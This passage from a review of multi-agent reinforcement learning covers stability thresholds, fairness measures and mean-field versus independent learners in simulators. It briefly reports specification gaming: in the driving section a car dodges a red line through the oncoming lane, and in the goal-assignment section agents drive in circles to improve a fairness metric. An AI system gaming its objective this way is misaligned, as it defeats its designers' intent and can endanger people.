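In the game with two equal roads, one driver changes the cost of a road by 1, so the condition requires a temperature above 99 for 100 drivers. At that temperature, a driver would still choose a road 27% of the time even if it cost 99 more than the other road. The condition is sufficient but far from necessary. If the Q-values move a tenth of the way to their targets at each step, a small imbalance among 100 drivers dies out at any temperature above about 2.6. This threshold is also proportional to $N-1$, so the condition scales correctly with the number of drivers but is about 38 times too strict.

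If the reward is a sum of two-player games, one with each neighbour, there is a second guarantee:

$$T_k>\tfrac12\,\sigma\,\lVert G\rVert$$

$\sigma$ measures how far the interests of two neighbours coincide. If every pair plays a zero-sum game, $\sigma$ is zero and any positive amount of exploration is enough. $\lVert G\rVert$ is the largest number of neighbours that any agent has. If every pair plays the same game, it can instead be the largest eigenvalue of the network's adjacency matrix, which is never larger than that count. This eigenvalue is 2 in a ring of any size. With 101 agents, it is 10 in a star, where 100 agents are each linked only to a central one, and 100 if all agents are linked to each other.

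Hussain and colleagues tested this in two rock-paper-scissors-type games known for cycles and chaos. With 15 agents and little exploration, policies kept swinging, sometimes across the whole range from 0 to 1. With enough exploration they settled, and less was enough when the agents were linked in a ring than when they were all linked to each other. The researchers then searched for the lowest temperature, which sets the amount of exploration, at which learning converged from all ten starting points. This temperature did not depend on the number of agents in a ring, grew in proportion to that number when all agents were linked, and grew more slowly in a star.

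High exploration moves the outcome away from a Nash equilibrium, so Hussain and colleagues repeatedly lower the temperature of whichever agent has the most to gain by deviating, and stop when learning no longer converges. In 500 random games with 15 agents in a ring, this brought the agents closer to a Nash equilibrium. The scheme requires a central observer who can see every agent's policy and set every agent's temperature, and independent learners have no such observer.

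### Neighbours matter more than numbers

*Stability of Multi-Agent Learning in Competitive Networks* (Hussain and Belardinelli, 2024) applies the approach of Sanders and colleagues to random games on networks where every agent has the same number of neighbours. The payoffs of two neighbours range from exactly opposed to unrelated. The condition for stability depends on the number of neighbours but not on the total number of agents, and learning needs more exploration to be stable the further the game is from zero-sum. In a simulation with 50 agents, a temperature of about 0.3 was enough to stabilise learning in a ring, while a fully connected network needed a much higher one. The theory is exact only when agents have very many actions, but simulations with 50 actions followed the same pattern.

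Real networks are rarely so regular. Leonte, Hussain and colleagues (2025), in *Convergence and Connectivity*, let chance decide whether each pair of agents is linked, with probability $p$, so an agent has $p(N-1)$ neighbours on average. With probability at least $1-\varepsilon$, the largest eigenvalue is then at most

$$(N-1)p+\sqrt{2(N-1)\,p(1-p)\ln\tfrac{2N}{\varepsilon}}+\tfrac23\ln\tfrac{2N}{\varepsilon}$$

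For 200 agents with ten neighbours each on average and $\varepsilon=0.05$, this bound is about 29. For 20,000 agents with the same average it is about 35, so a hundredfold increase in the population barely matters if the number of neighbours stays the same. (The printed theorem compares the temperature with this bound alone, but the lemma behind it also multiplies by the measure of shared interests.)

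In simulations of a rock-paper-scissors variant with $p=0.05$, a temperature below 2 was enough for all 50 runs to converge, even with more than 150 agents. With $p=0.75$, learning could fail with only 25 agents. Each agent had about 18 neighbours in the smaller population and about eight in the larger one. Leonte and colleagues saw the same trend in a game whose payoffs differ from link to link, a case their theorem does not cover.

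They also divided 200 agents into five communities, with a different link probability inside each and a link probability of 0.1 between them. Learning settled at lower temperatures in the sparsely linked communities than in the dense ones. The theorem sets one temperature for all agents, based on the densest community, so giving each sub-population its own temperature may reduce total exploration. So far only simulations support this.

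### What averages and sub-populations change

If an agent's reward is the average over its neighbours instead of the sum, one neighbour's influence $\delta_k$ is inversely proportional to the number of neighbours. The product $\delta_k|\mathcal N_k|$ and the required temperature then stay the same however many agents there are. MF-Q assumes rewards of this averaged kind, but whether an agent's rewards grow with the population depends on the task. Dividing all rewards by $N$ has only the same effect as raising the temperature $N$-fold.

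Giving agents the average as an input does not prevent overreaction. In the road game, the drivers respond only to total traffic and still overshoot.

Splitting the drivers into sub-populations with separate averages would not help either if they all still updated every day, but having the groups take turns would. With five equal groups, one updating each day, the daily factor becomes $1-\eta N/10$, and the stability limit at $\eta=0.05$ rises from 80 drivers to 400. However, small populations, which were already stable, would learn more slowly. Algorithms that reassign agents to groups during training add another disturbance, because an agent's inputs change whenever its group does.

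Sub-populations can also differ in how they learn. In *Dual Reinforcement Learning Synergy in Resource Allocation*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) studied 301 agents who repeatedly choose between two resources. Agents on the less crowded resource win 1, and the rest lose 1. Everyone sees which resource was less crowded in each of the last three rounds. Some agents are Q-learners, who keep a table of 16 values and act at random 1% of the time. The others use an older, "classical" rule. Each has two fixed plans, drawn at random, that assign an action to each of the eight possible histories, and follows whichever would have scored better so far.

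Zhang and colleagues measured volatility, the average squared deviation from an even split divided by the number of agents. It is 0.25 if every agent chooses at random. A population of only Q-learners had lower volatility than that, and adding classical agents reduced it further, until they made up about 73% of the population. Above that share, volatility jumped. Near it, some runs ended with low volatility and others with high volatility under identical settings.

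The improvement occurs because the two sub-populations offset each other's swings. When there are few classical agents, most Q-learners fall into two groups of about equal size that stick to opposite resources. A third group tends to choose the resource that has won recently, which counteracts the movements of the classical agents. This third group grows as classical agents are added, but once they exceed 73% of the population, too few Q-learners remain to balance them. Mixing learning rules can therefore reduce these swings, but only up to a point that would be hard to predict. The experiments cover one simple game, mostly at one population size, and they measure how evenly agents use the resources, not whether each agent's policy settles.

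### Tables and neural networks

These thresholds and proofs of chaos all apply to agents that store a few numbers each, and most apply to games without a changing state. Leonte and colleagues leave games with states to future work. None of the papers derives a threshold for neural networks. Deep methods add other sources of instability, such as replayed experience from old policies, but they also add some safeguards. For example, PPO limits the size of each update, which has a similar effect to a small $\eta$. Parameter sharing could make overshooting more likely, because one update changes every agent at once.

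Deep reinforcement learning experiments with hundreds of agents, such as those in Battle, mostly report rewards or win rates, which can look steady while the policies keep changing. In the two-road game, the 100 drivers who switch roads every day have an average cost of 75 each time, so a graph of their rewards would be flat. To find out whether a large population has settled, an experimenter has to record how much the policies change from one update to the next.

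## Who gains and who loses when agents are averaged or grouped?

An average reward can hide instability, and it can also hide inequality, because it can be high even if some agents earn almost nothing. This inequality matters when the agents act for people or firms, such as drivers or bidders. *Survey on Fair Reinforcement Learning* (Gajane, Saxena and colleagues, 2022) separates work on discrimination by attributes such as race or gender from work on dividing resources and meeting other predefined constraints. Fairness research on many learning agents is mostly about dividing resources.

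### Measures of fairness

Suppose a population has 900 agents of one type and 100 of another. Policy P pays 1 to each of the 900 and 0 to each of the 100. Policy Q pays everyone 0.85. Besides the average, a planner can compare the two policies by four measures:

- The coefficient of variation is the standard deviation of the agents' rewards divided by their average. It is 0 when all rewards are equal.
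- The worst-off agent's reward is the lowest that anyone receives. Maximising it is the max-min rule.
- Proportional fairness maximises the sum of the logarithms of the rewards, or equivalently their geometric mean. Doubling a poor agent's reward then counts as much as doubling a rich agent's.
- Equality between groups means that knowing an agent's group does not help to predict its reward. Grupen, Selman and Lee (2021), in *Cooperative Multi-Agent Fairness and Equivariant Policies*, write this as $I(R;Z)=0$, where $I$ is the mutual information between the rewards $R$ and the groups $Z$.

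| Measure | Policy P | Policy Q |
|---|---|---|
| Average reward | 0.9 | 0.85 |
| Coefficient of variation | 0.33 | 0 |
| Worst-off agent | 0 | 0.85 |
| Geometric mean | 0 | 0.85 |
| Gap between the types' averages | 1 | 0 |

A planner who maximises the average picks P. Every other measure favours Q.

The measures do not always agree. Suppose that P paid the minority 0.3 instead of 0. The max-min rule would still favour Q, but the geometric mean of P would be 0.89, so proportional fairness would favour P. Both rules belong to a family called α-fairness, which scores a list of rewards $v_1,\dots,v_N$ by

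$$W_\alpha=\left(\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N v_i^{1-\alpha}\right)^{1/(1-\alpha)}$$

With $\alpha=0$ this is the average. As $\alpha$ approaches 1 it becomes the geometric mean, which *A General Incentives-Based Framework for Fairness in Multi-agent Resource Allocation* (2025) also calls the Nash welfare metric. As $\alpha$ goes to infinity it becomes the lowest reward. With $\alpha=2$ the modified P scores 0.81, so the planner chooses Q again.

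Proportional fairness also protects small groups less than large ones. With 100 minority agents, it favours P when P gives them a reward above about 0.2. With 10 minority agents among 1,000, any reward above about 0.0000001 is enough. The max-min rule ignores group size, but it lets a single agent with poor prospects decide the policy for everyone. The generalised Gini function is a compromise that sorts the rewards from lowest to highest and usually gives the lower ones more weight. *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that putting all the weight on the lowest reward gives the max-min rule.

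A different weakness of pure equality measures is that they ignore total reward. A policy that gives every agent a reward of 0.1 has a coefficient of variation of 0 and no gap between groups, just like Q. *Fair Policy Optimization in Major-Minor Weakly Coupled Markov Decision Processes* (2026) rules out such measures by requiring that a fairness measure never fall when some agents gain and nobody loses. The coefficient of variation fails this test because raising only one agent's reward from 0.1 to 0.2 increases it, which counts as less fair.

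### Equal chances and equal results

In the example with one fixed-time road and one that slows with traffic, the planner sends half the drivers down each. Half then pay 1 and half pay ½. If every driver tosses a fair coin each morning, each expects to pay

$$\tfrac12\cdot1+\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac12=\tfrac34$$

The drivers all have the same chances each day, but their costs differ by evening. These differences average out over time, and after 100 days a driver's average cost typically lies within about 0.025 of ¾. If the planner instead tossed the coins once and kept the assignment, the chances would still be equal, but half the drivers would permanently have twice the cost of the others. Swapping the two halves every day gives all drivers the same total cost over every two days, without coin tosses.

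Whether a planner values the alternation depends on when it applies the fairness rule. If it applies the max-min rule to each day's results, it rates the optimum and the selfish equilibrium equally, because someone has a cost of 1 however the traffic splits. If it applies the rule to expected costs, it rates the optimum better, at ¾ instead of 1. *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues for the second approach, taking each party's expected return before applying the welfare function. Earlier work had maximised the expected value of the welfare function.

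For identical agents, expected rewards can be made fair without lowering the average. Randomly assigning the roles in the policies with the highest average reward, however unequal those roles are, gives every agent exactly that average in expectation. No measure in the table could therefore rank a plan with a lower average above this one. Mean-field control maximises this average, for instance in *Mean-Field Controls with Q-learning for Cooperative MARL* (2020).

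The argument fails when agents differ by type. An agent from the minority of 100 cannot earn 1 by drawing a majority agent's role, because policy P gives it 0 in any role. Shuffling removes inequality caused by roles but not by differences between agents.

### Rewarding agents for staying near the average

Jiang and Lu (2019), in *Learning Fairness in Multi-Agent Systems*, trained agents to keep their own earnings close to everyone else's. Their method, the Fair-Efficient Network (FEN), replaces each agent's reward with

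$$\hat r_i=\frac{\bar u/c}{\varepsilon+|u_i/\bar u-1|}$$

where $u_i$ is what agent $i$ has earned per step so far, $\bar u$ is the average of this over all agents, $c$ is the largest possible reward per step, and $\varepsilon$ is 0.1. With $c=1$ and $\bar u=0.2$, an agent exactly at the average receives 2, and an agent 50% above or below it receives 0.33. The numerator encourages agents to raise the average, and the denominator discourages them from moving away from it.

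One policy has trouble learning both to earn reward and to share it fairly, so each agent has a controller that picks one of four sub-policies every 25 or 50 steps. One sub-policy maximises the ordinary reward. The others learn to behave differently from one another, which gives the controller ways to hold back. After training, the controller mostly used the reward-seeking sub-policy when the agent had earned less than average, and the others when it had earned more.

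In the first test, four agents shared one resource that only one of them could occupy at a time. Perfect sharing would give each agent 0.25 per step:

| Method | Resource in use | Coefficient of variation | Worst-off agent | Best-off agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent learners | 96% | 1.57 | 0 | 0.88 |
| Shared average reward | 84% | 0.75 | 0.05 | 0.46 |
| Shared reward of the worst-off agent | 47% | 0.30 | 0.07 | 0.16 |
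| FEN without the controller | 57% | 0.22 | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| FEN | 90% | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.28 |

FEN helped the worst-off agent more than directly optimising that agent's reward did. Jiang and Lu explain that the minimum reward depends on every agent's behaviour, so a single agent can hardly influence it, whereas each FEN agent can control its own distance from the average.

In the second test, ten agents hunted ghosts and grew larger and faster with each one they ate. Independent learners ate 791 ghosts in total, but one agent ate about 200 and another ate only one. FEN agents ate 830, with between 79 and 94 each. The difference in totals is smaller than the variation between runs, so the safe conclusion is that equality did not lower the total here. In the third test, five agents collected gems to make different parts of one product. FEN made 48 products, while the best alternative made 23.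 In that task, the fair outcome is nearly the same as the efficient one, because the agent that makes the fewest parts limits the output.

FEN assumes that no single agent can change the average much, which is a poor approximation with four agents but would improve with hundreds. The agents also don't need a central observer. In the ghost task, they did equally well when they estimated the average by exchanging figures with agents in view. The method therefore looks suited to large populations, but Jiang and Lu did not test it with more than ten agents.

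### Shared policies and the need for roles

Grupen and colleagues studied a team with a single shared goal, three pursuers chasing an evader. They varied the pursuers' speed, as a stand-in for skill, from 1.2 to 0.4 times the evader's. Pursuers that shared the reward for a capture still caught the evader reliably at half its speed. Pursuers rewarded only for their own captures did much worse once they were no faster than the evader.

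In the successful teams, two agents herded the evader towards a third, which made most of the captures. All three received the same reward during training, so the inequality was in who was credited with the captures.

To prevent this, Grupen and colleagues gave all pursuers the same network weights, a method they call Fair-E. This is parameter sharing, so the network cannot treat an agent differently because of its identity. The team's joint policy is then equivariant, so if two agents swap places, their actions swap too. Grupen and colleagues proved that such a policy satisfies $I(R;Z)=0$ if the agents are identical and equally likely to start in each position.

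A shared policy also stops agents from specialising. As speed dropped below 0.9, the Fair-E team's success fell much faster than that of an unconstrained team. A softer version, Fair-ER, gives each pursuer its own network and penalises it for acting differently from its teammates in the same state. Fair-ER achieved equality with little or no loss of success down to a speed of about 0.8, and with growing losses below that. A moderate penalty kept most of the team's success down to about 0.7, with a small loss of equality. The strongest penalty did worse than full sharing.

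Grupen and colleagues conclude that fairness reduces team performance only a little when agents are skilled but a lot when they are not. That loss comes from preventing agents from taking different roles, though, and random assignment avoids it. If the three networks were assigned at random to the three identical pursuers before each chase, every pursuer would have the same chance of making the capture and the team would perform just as well. Equal results within a single chase would still be impossible.

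### Fair goals for moving agents

Aloor, Nayak and colleagues (2024), in *Cooperation and Fairness in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to spread out over a set of goals so that each agent travels about the same distance. At every training step, the algorithm assigns each agent a goal and penalises the agent for its distance from it. The efficient version chooses the assignment with the shortest total distance, and the fair version chooses the one that minimises the longest distance any agent must travel. The fair version can also include a bonus that grows as the coefficient of variation of the distances travelled so far falls. After training, the agents choose their own goals based on what they can observe nearby.

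All training used three agents. The table compares the fair version with the bonus against the efficient version, over 100 test episodes for each team size. Fairness is the inverse of the coefficient of variation, so higher is better:

| Agents | Fairness, efficient version | Fairness, fair version | Change in fairness | Change in total distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.86 | 2.09 | +12% | −1% |
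| 5 | 1.36 | 1.71 | +26% | +2% |
| 7 | 1.16 | 1.40 | +21% | +10% |
| 10 | 1.05 | 1.30 | +24% | +16% |

On average, the fair version was 21% fairer and its agents travelled 7% further. But the extra distance rose steadily with the number of agents, while fairness stopped improving beyond five agents. The area stayed the same size, so the trend may come from crowding as much as from the number of agents.

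Part of the extra distance is wasted. In crowded tests, agents loitered near the goals to even out the distances they travelled. This is the weakness of the coefficient of variation in practice, because an agent that has travelled too little can improve the measure by driving in circles. With ten agents, the fair assignment without the bonus was just as fair as with it, and its agents travelled 9% less.

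Aloor and colleagues also ran FEN in this task, and only 10% of its agents reached a goal, so FEN's results in its own three tests may not carry over to other tasks. None of these experiments used more than ten agents, so they don't show how the three methods perform at the population sizes that mean-field methods are designed for.

### Constraints inside mean-field methods

A planner can also keep the average as its objective and add fairness as a constraint. Mondal, Aggarwal and Ukkusuri (2022), in *Mean-Field Approximation of Cooperative Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning (CMARL)*, studied the problem

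$$\max_\pi V^R(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad V^C(\pi)\le0$$

where $V^R$ is the discounted average reward of the population and $V^C$ is the discounted average of some cost. A policy that just meets the constraint in an infinite population may break it in a finite one, because chance pushes the cost up. Mondal and colleagues therefore tighten the constraint slightly in the infinite model. They prove that the resulting policy meets the original constraint with $N$ agents, and that its reward is within order

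$$\frac{\sqrt{|X|}+\sqrt{|U|}}{\sqrt N}$$

of the best possible, where $|X|$ and $|U|$ are the numbers of states and actions. The theorem requires a large enough population, in which agents do not react too strongly to one another, and a policy that meets the constraint with room to spare.

A constraint on the average reward does not protect a minority. Policy P, for example, easily meets a planner's requirement that the average reward be at least 0.85. If an agent's state includes its type, the planner can define a cost that applies only to the minority. Let the cost be 0 for majority agents and $0.8-r$ for a minority agent that earns $r$. The average cost is then at most 0 exactly when the minority earns at least 0.8 on average. Protecting a small group requires a larger population, because an error of 0.01 in the average over everyone can be an error of 0.1 in the average of a group that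 makes up a tenth of the population.

In the largest experiment with a fairness constraint, Jusup, Pásztor and colleagues (2025, *Scalable Ride-Sourcing Vehicle Rebalancing with Service Accessibility Guarantee*) simulated 18,000 taxis in the centre of Shenzhen, using trip records from 2016. Every 20 minutes, a shared policy decides whether and where to move each vacant taxi. The reward depends on how many taxis find passengers and on how well the positions of available taxis match demand. Without a fairness constraint, such a policy can neglect districts with little demand.

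To prevent this, the planner sets a floor on the entropy of the available vehicles' distribution. If $\mu(z)$ is the share of those vehicles in zone $z$, the entropy is

$$-\sum_z\mu(z)\ln\mu(z)$$

which is highest when the vehicles are evenly spread. (The paper's formula lacks the first $\mu$, which must be a misprint, since without it an even spread would score lowest.) Training adds the logarithm of the margin above the floor to the reward. This term falls towards minus infinity as the margin disappears, which keeps the policy well clear of the floor.

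Raising the floor from zero to half the maximum entropy lowered the share of vehicles with passengers by less than 5% in the best case. More zones had a vehicle available, and the other measures of service worsened sharply only when the floor was very high. However, demand in the area was already fairly balanced. About 70% of vehicles found passengers without any repositioning, and two standard planning methods did no better. Ensuring fairness could lower the share of vehicles with passengers more in a city with less balanced demand.

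An entropy floor is also a loose guarantee. Vehicles operate in 471 zones, and a fleet spread evenly over just 22 of them reaches half the maximum entropy, while one spread evenly over about 187 reaches 85%. The trained policies did better than this because training kept them above the floor. But the constraint does not require service in any particular district, so a planner who wants to protect one needs a separate floor for it.

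The constraint protects riders but not drivers, who earn nothing while repositioning. Jusup and colleagues describe the fixed odds of repositioning as an implicit form of fairness to drivers, but this is equality of chances at best. They do not compare the earnings of individual drivers, so the results do not show whether some drivers lose more than others.

The approach goes back to *Safe Model-Based Multi-Agent Mean-Field Reinforcement Learning* (2023), which applied an entropy floor to the same city and suggested that service access would become an important fairness constraint as shared transport spreads. For drones, *Mean Field Deep Reinforcement Learning for Fair and Efficient UAV Control* (Chen, Qi and colleagues, 2021) combined a mean-field method with an explicit fairness aim.

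### Do shared networks and learned groups favour the majority?

No study seems to have tested this question directly. A direct test would take a large population with a known minority and compare that minority's rewards under shared networks, separate networks and learned groups. Grupen and colleagues' proof assumes identical agents, and the experiments with FEN and fair goals report no results for a minority type.

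There are good reasons to expect a bias toward the majority, even if nobody intends one. Suppose all 1,000 agents share one Q-network that does not receive an agent's type. One action gives majority agents a reward of 1 and minority agents 0, and another gives everyone 0.85. The network learns from everyone's experience, so it values the first action at the average reward of 0.9 and the second at 0.85. Every agent therefore takes the first action, which is policy P.

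Adding the type as an input lets the network distinguish the two cases. But training minimises the total error over all samples, nine tenths of which come from the majority, so a network too small to fit both types well will mostly fit the majority. Separate networks avoid this problem, but the minority's network then trains on only a tenth of the data.

Learned groups can hide a minority too. Suppose k-means has to divide agents on a line into two groups, with 450 agents at 0, 450 at 1 and a minority of 100 at 2. K-means minimises the sum of squared distances to the group centres. That sum is 225 if the minority has its own group and about 82 if it is merged with the agents at 1. The best grouping therefore splits the majority in half and puts the minority in a group where it makes up less than a fifth of the members. Three groups would keep the minority separate, but a designer who doesn't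 know about it has no reason to choose three.

Existing experiments with large populations offer only hints about who gains and who loses. In Yardim and He's simulation of 1,000 taxis, one shared policy earned more on average than separate networks, but some taxis may still have earned less. In Yu's Bar Game, the best outcome has 60 of the 100 agents going out. The average reward is then 0.6 per agent, whether the same 60 go out every night and earn 1 each time while the other 40 earn nothing, or the agents take turns and all earn 0.6 on average.

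### Setting a floor for each group

Sub-population models have an advantage here because they keep a separate summary for each type and can also output each type's reward. The planner can then choose how much weight to give each type. If the planner weights the two types equally, whatever their sizes, P scores 0.5 and Q scores 0.85, so it picks Q.

The planner could instead keep the ordinary average and require that the minority earn at least 0.8. Suppose it can mix the two policies by using P a fraction $\theta$ of the time. The minority then earns $0.85(1-\theta)$ on average, so $\theta$ can be at most about 0.06. At that limit the population's average is 0.853, which is 0.047 lower than under P. The floor has the same effect as maximising a weighted average in which each minority agent counts about 1.6 times as much as a majority agent. Mondal and colleagues' algorithm finds such weights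 by adjusting a multiplier on the constraint as it trains the policy.

A floor protects only the groups the designer has thought of, and only on average. The minority's 0.8 could be the average of 80 agents that earn 1 and 20 that earn nothing. Weights for individual agents avoid both problems. In *α-fair heterogeneous agent reinforcement learning* (2026), the higher an agent's expected return, the less its gains count when the policies are updated. Under proportional fairness, gains at an expected return of 0.1 count ten times as much as gains at 1, whatever group the agent belongs to. But the algorithm then has to estimate an expected return for every agent, and mean-field methods exist largely to avoid tracking agents individually.

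## Do these methods beat independent learners, and where are they used?

Independent learning is the main competitor of mean-field methods. Makkar and colleagues wrote in September 2026 that the dominant approach in advertising auctions, traffic routing and recommendation systems is still to optimise each agent's policy separately, treating the other agents as a fixed environment. This can fail when many agents adopt the same policy. Suppose each of two roads takes one minute for every percent of drivers who use it, and past records show 30% on road A and 70% on road B. A policy optimised for one driver picks A, because it takes 30 minutes instead of 70. If a company then installs that policy in every car, road A takes 100 minutes.

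Training in a simulator reduces the problem, because the simulated agents change their behaviour as the policy improves. In self-play, each agent learns among copies of itself.

### Why one shared network goes so far

Early mean-field papers mostly compared their methods with independent Q-learning and simple actor-critics. The usual independent learner today is independent PPO (IPPO). *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that IPPO should do poorly in theory, because the environment changes as the other agents learn, but that later work found it a strong baseline in some cooperative tasks after modest tuning. Mean-field researchers now use IPPO as a baseline too. For example, *Recurrent Structural Policy Gradient for Partially Observable Mean Field Games* (2026) includes it because it copes well with non-stationarity.

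PPO changes the policy only a little in each update, so the other agents' behaviour shifts slowly. It also learns from recent experience instead of the outdated transitions in a replay buffer.

Computing needs also grow slowly as agents are added. According to *Scaling Curriculum Learning For Autonomous Driving* (2026), training a single policy saves time and memory, and batched simulators speed up learning by running hundreds to thousands of traffic scenes at once. Separate networks are practical too. *EU-ETS under attack?* (2026), which applies multi-agent learning to the power sector, notes that under IPPO each agent's networks stay the same size as agents join, so total memory grows only linearly. In *SocialJax* (2025), a suite of social dilemma games, IPPO learned equally well with shared and separate networks, and training took almost the same time.

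Parallel worlds also reduce the noise from other agents' exploration. By Yang and Liu's variance formula, if every agent contributes equally, the gradient estimate of an agent among 150 has 150 times the variance it would have if the agent were alone. Averaging over 38,400 independent worlds reduces this to 0.4% of the variance of a lone agent in one world.

### Self-play in driving simulators

*Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) presents Gigaflow, a simulator that runs 38,400 worlds. Each world holds up to 150 road users, all controlled by one network with six million weights. Each agent observes the positions and speeds of nearby traffic but not the other drivers' goals.

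The network pools information about the observed vehicles by taking the maximum of each learned feature, so the order of the vehicles doesn't matter. A maximum can preserve a warning about one speeding car among 20 slow ones, while an average would dilute it. The learners train independently but still use a summary of their neighbours.

Gigaflow also handles mixed populations without dividing them into groups. Its network takes as input each agent's type, such as truck, cyclist or pedestrian, and randomly drawn reward weights that make some drivers cautious and others aggressive.

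The table compares three self-play studies. Years of experience add up the driving time of all simulated agents.

| Study | Agents per world | Experience | Training time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cusumano-Towner and colleagues | Up to 150 | 9,500 years | Under 10 days on 8 GPUs | Beat the previous best on three driving benchmarks |
| Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* | 32 | 630 years | 8–10 days on 1 GPU | Scored 30 on a benchmark where Gigaflow scored 93 |
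| Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* | Up to 32 | 63 years | 15 hours on 1 GPU | Caused a collision in 2.1% of tests among recorded human traffic |

Gigaflow's full run covered more than a trillion transitions and 1.6 billion km. It cost under $5 per million km, or less than about $8,000 in total. A single researcher can afford shorter runs. For example, *Uncertainty-Driven Self-Play for Robust Multi-Agent Driving Policies* (2026) trained 32 agents per scene for 1.5 billion steps in about nine hours on one T4 graphics card.

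Results depend heavily on the amount of experience. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues tested cars on a motorway where an accident blocked all lanes but one. After $10^8$ transitions, the cars left their lanes and crashed. After $10^9$, they avoided collisions but could not merge across several lanes. They all got through reliably only after $10^{11}$. Training for 2,000 rounds of Battle, with 128 soldiers and 400 steps per round, produces at most about $10^8$ transitions. The tasks differ too much to compare directly, but some early experiments may have stopped before the independent learners had learned to coordinate.

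Sisask and colleagues worked towards reproducing Gigaflow with a smaller budget. Their low score on the CARLA benchmark has little to do with the number of agents. CARLA penalises cars that ignore stop signs, but their training did not, because most of the corresponding lines in their map are for yield signs. They also trained on a map of Tartu in Estonia, while Gigaflow used variants of CARLA's own maps.

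Of 110 inspected red-light violations by a second network, a transformer, about 84% arose because CARLA applies a stricter rule to cars that have already crossed the line when the light changes. In the other 16%, the car had learned to drive around the red line through the oncoming lane, where training did not penalise it. The transformer's collisions with vehicles and pedestrians were broadly similar to Gigaflow's.

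Cornelisse and colleagues gave agents a reward of 1 for reaching a destination and −1 for colliding or leaving the road. The agents collided in 1.0% of tests among copies of themselves, but self-play can produce driving conventions that people do not share, which is another case of the problem of multiple equilibria. Adding a penalty for departing from a policy that imitated 30 minutes of human driving lowered the rate of at-fault collisions among recorded human traffic from 2.1% to 0.7%. An imitation-based method trained on 52 days of driving had a rate of 1.6%.

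All these results come from simulation. *Pictura* (2026) notes that agents in such simulators act on exact information about their surroundings that few if any on-board sensors can supply. Gigaflow's 3 million km between incidents was measured in traffic where the same policy controls every agent and prioritises safety, so it is not comparable with human accident rates.

These studies also don't show how independent learners perform when thousands of agents all affect one another. Gigaflow can simulate 5.8 million agents at once, but never more than 150 in one world, and most of an agent's reward depends on its own driving and the cars around it.

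### When the reward arrives late

Independent learning can fail when agents receive their reward only at the end of an episode. In *Emergent Charging Coordination in Electric Delivery Fleets* (2026), vehicles decide how much to charge during a shift, and the reward covers the whole episode. Independent PPO (IPPO) with shared parameters did not train, because the reward cannot be traced to any one vehicle's decision.

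The solution was to let one vehicle learn while the others followed a frozen policy drawn from a pool of earlier versions of the network. This kept the learner's environment stationary during each episode, and the variety of earlier versions prepared it for different fleet behaviour. However, each episode provided training data from only one vehicle instead of the whole fleet.

### Comparisons at an equal budget

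An "equal budget" can mean equal simulated steps or equal hardware and time, among other things. IPPO collects one sample per agent in each simulated step, while a mean-field controller collects only one in total. With 200 agents, an equal number of steps therefore gives IPPO 200 times as many samples, although samples from the same step are not independent. When Sisask and colleagues gave their two networks equal hardware and time, one trained on 630 years of driving and the other on 57.

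The most informative comparison at a few hundred agents is by Cui, Hauck and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Decentralized Partially Observable Mean Field Control for Artificial Collective Behavior*. They trained 200 simulated agents to gather in one place or move in the same direction, with each agent seeing only part of its surroundings. During training, a central network gives all agents the same rule, as in M3FPPO, but the rule depends on each agent's observation instead of its state.

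After training, the agents can work without the central network, because the path of a very large population is predictable and each agent can follow the planned sequence of rules. This works only if the central network does not randomise. If it picked A or B at random and sent everyone there, agents that each picked at random after training would split between the two.

Cui, Hauck and colleagues compared their mean-field method with IPPO and MAPPO, using the same hyperparameters and network designs for all three and averaging each over three runs. The mean-field method was usually on par with the other two. IPPO did about as well even though the agents shared one reward, which should have made credit assignment hard for it with this many agents. The plots compare the baselines' learning curves with the mean-field method's best return, which, if anything, favours the mean-field method.

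Mean-field PPO led on three of five tasks in the major-minor study, but Cui and colleagues chose tasks that fit their model's assumptions, so the results do not show how the method performs when agents interact in other ways. The experiments took around 300,000 processor-core hours, which helps explain why researchers rarely retune every baseline.

A mean-field summary can also shrink the input to a centralised critic, which otherwise grows with the number of agents. *Learning Large-Scale Competitive Team Behaviors with Mean-Field Interactions* (2025) presents MF-MAPPO, an algorithm for competing teams that trains one critic per team. Each critic takes only the two teams' distributions as input, so its input size does not depend on the number of agents.

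At least one earlier comparison put the independent learners at a disadvantage. *Discrete-Time Mean Field Control with Environment States* (2021) trained shared-parameter PPO for 400,000 steps on a scheduling problem and the mean-field method for 2 million. PPO became unstable with more than four agents and kept failing even with more steps. But it used the same hyperparameters as the mean-field method, including a batch of 4,000 samples. The driving policies that train stably with 32 agents use batches of about 131,000, so the failure may be due more to the settings than to independent learning.

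In Makkar and colleagues' routing game, all the models had the same training budget, and the one without population data did worst. It had only logged data, so it could not simulate more experience to make up for the missing information. Mean-field models have a clearer advantage when only logged data is available than when there is a fast simulator.

### What the benchmarks leave out

Much of the evidence for mean-field and grouping methods comes from small grid worlds, especially Battle, with populations of 20 to a few hundred. Results in these tests can depend as much on the baseline as on the method. Independent Q-learning did far better than MF-AC in the original Battle experiments but won no games in the *SCoUT* comparison, where it trained for only 4 million steps.

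The driving studies, conversely, compare self-play with hand-designed planners, imitation learning and earlier self-play policies, but not with mean-field methods. They also measure collisions and completed routes rather than exploitability, so they do not show how much a single driver could gain by breaking the common convention.

### From simulation to real use

The applied mean-field and grouping studies are also simulations, though some use real records of demand:

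| Task | Population | What the method averages or groups | Result | Data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repositioning taxis in Shenzhen (Jusup and colleagues) | 18,000 taxis | Share of vehicles in each zone | A guarantee of wider coverage lowered the share of taxis with passengers by under 5% in the best case | Real trips |
| Moving shared bicycles in New York (Nooshi and He) | 106 regions | Learned groups of agents | Met 77.2% of requests, compared with 43.8% for one network shared by all agents | Real trips |
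| Aligning a swarm (Cui, Hauck and colleagues) | 200 agents | Distribution of the agents' states | Usually on par with IPPO and MAPPO | Artificial |

The taxi study is by far the largest, but its figure in the table is the loss from imposing a constraint, not a gain over independent learners. In the bicycle study, separate networks did better than a single shared one, probably because the regions differ, so a shared network is not always a strong baseline.

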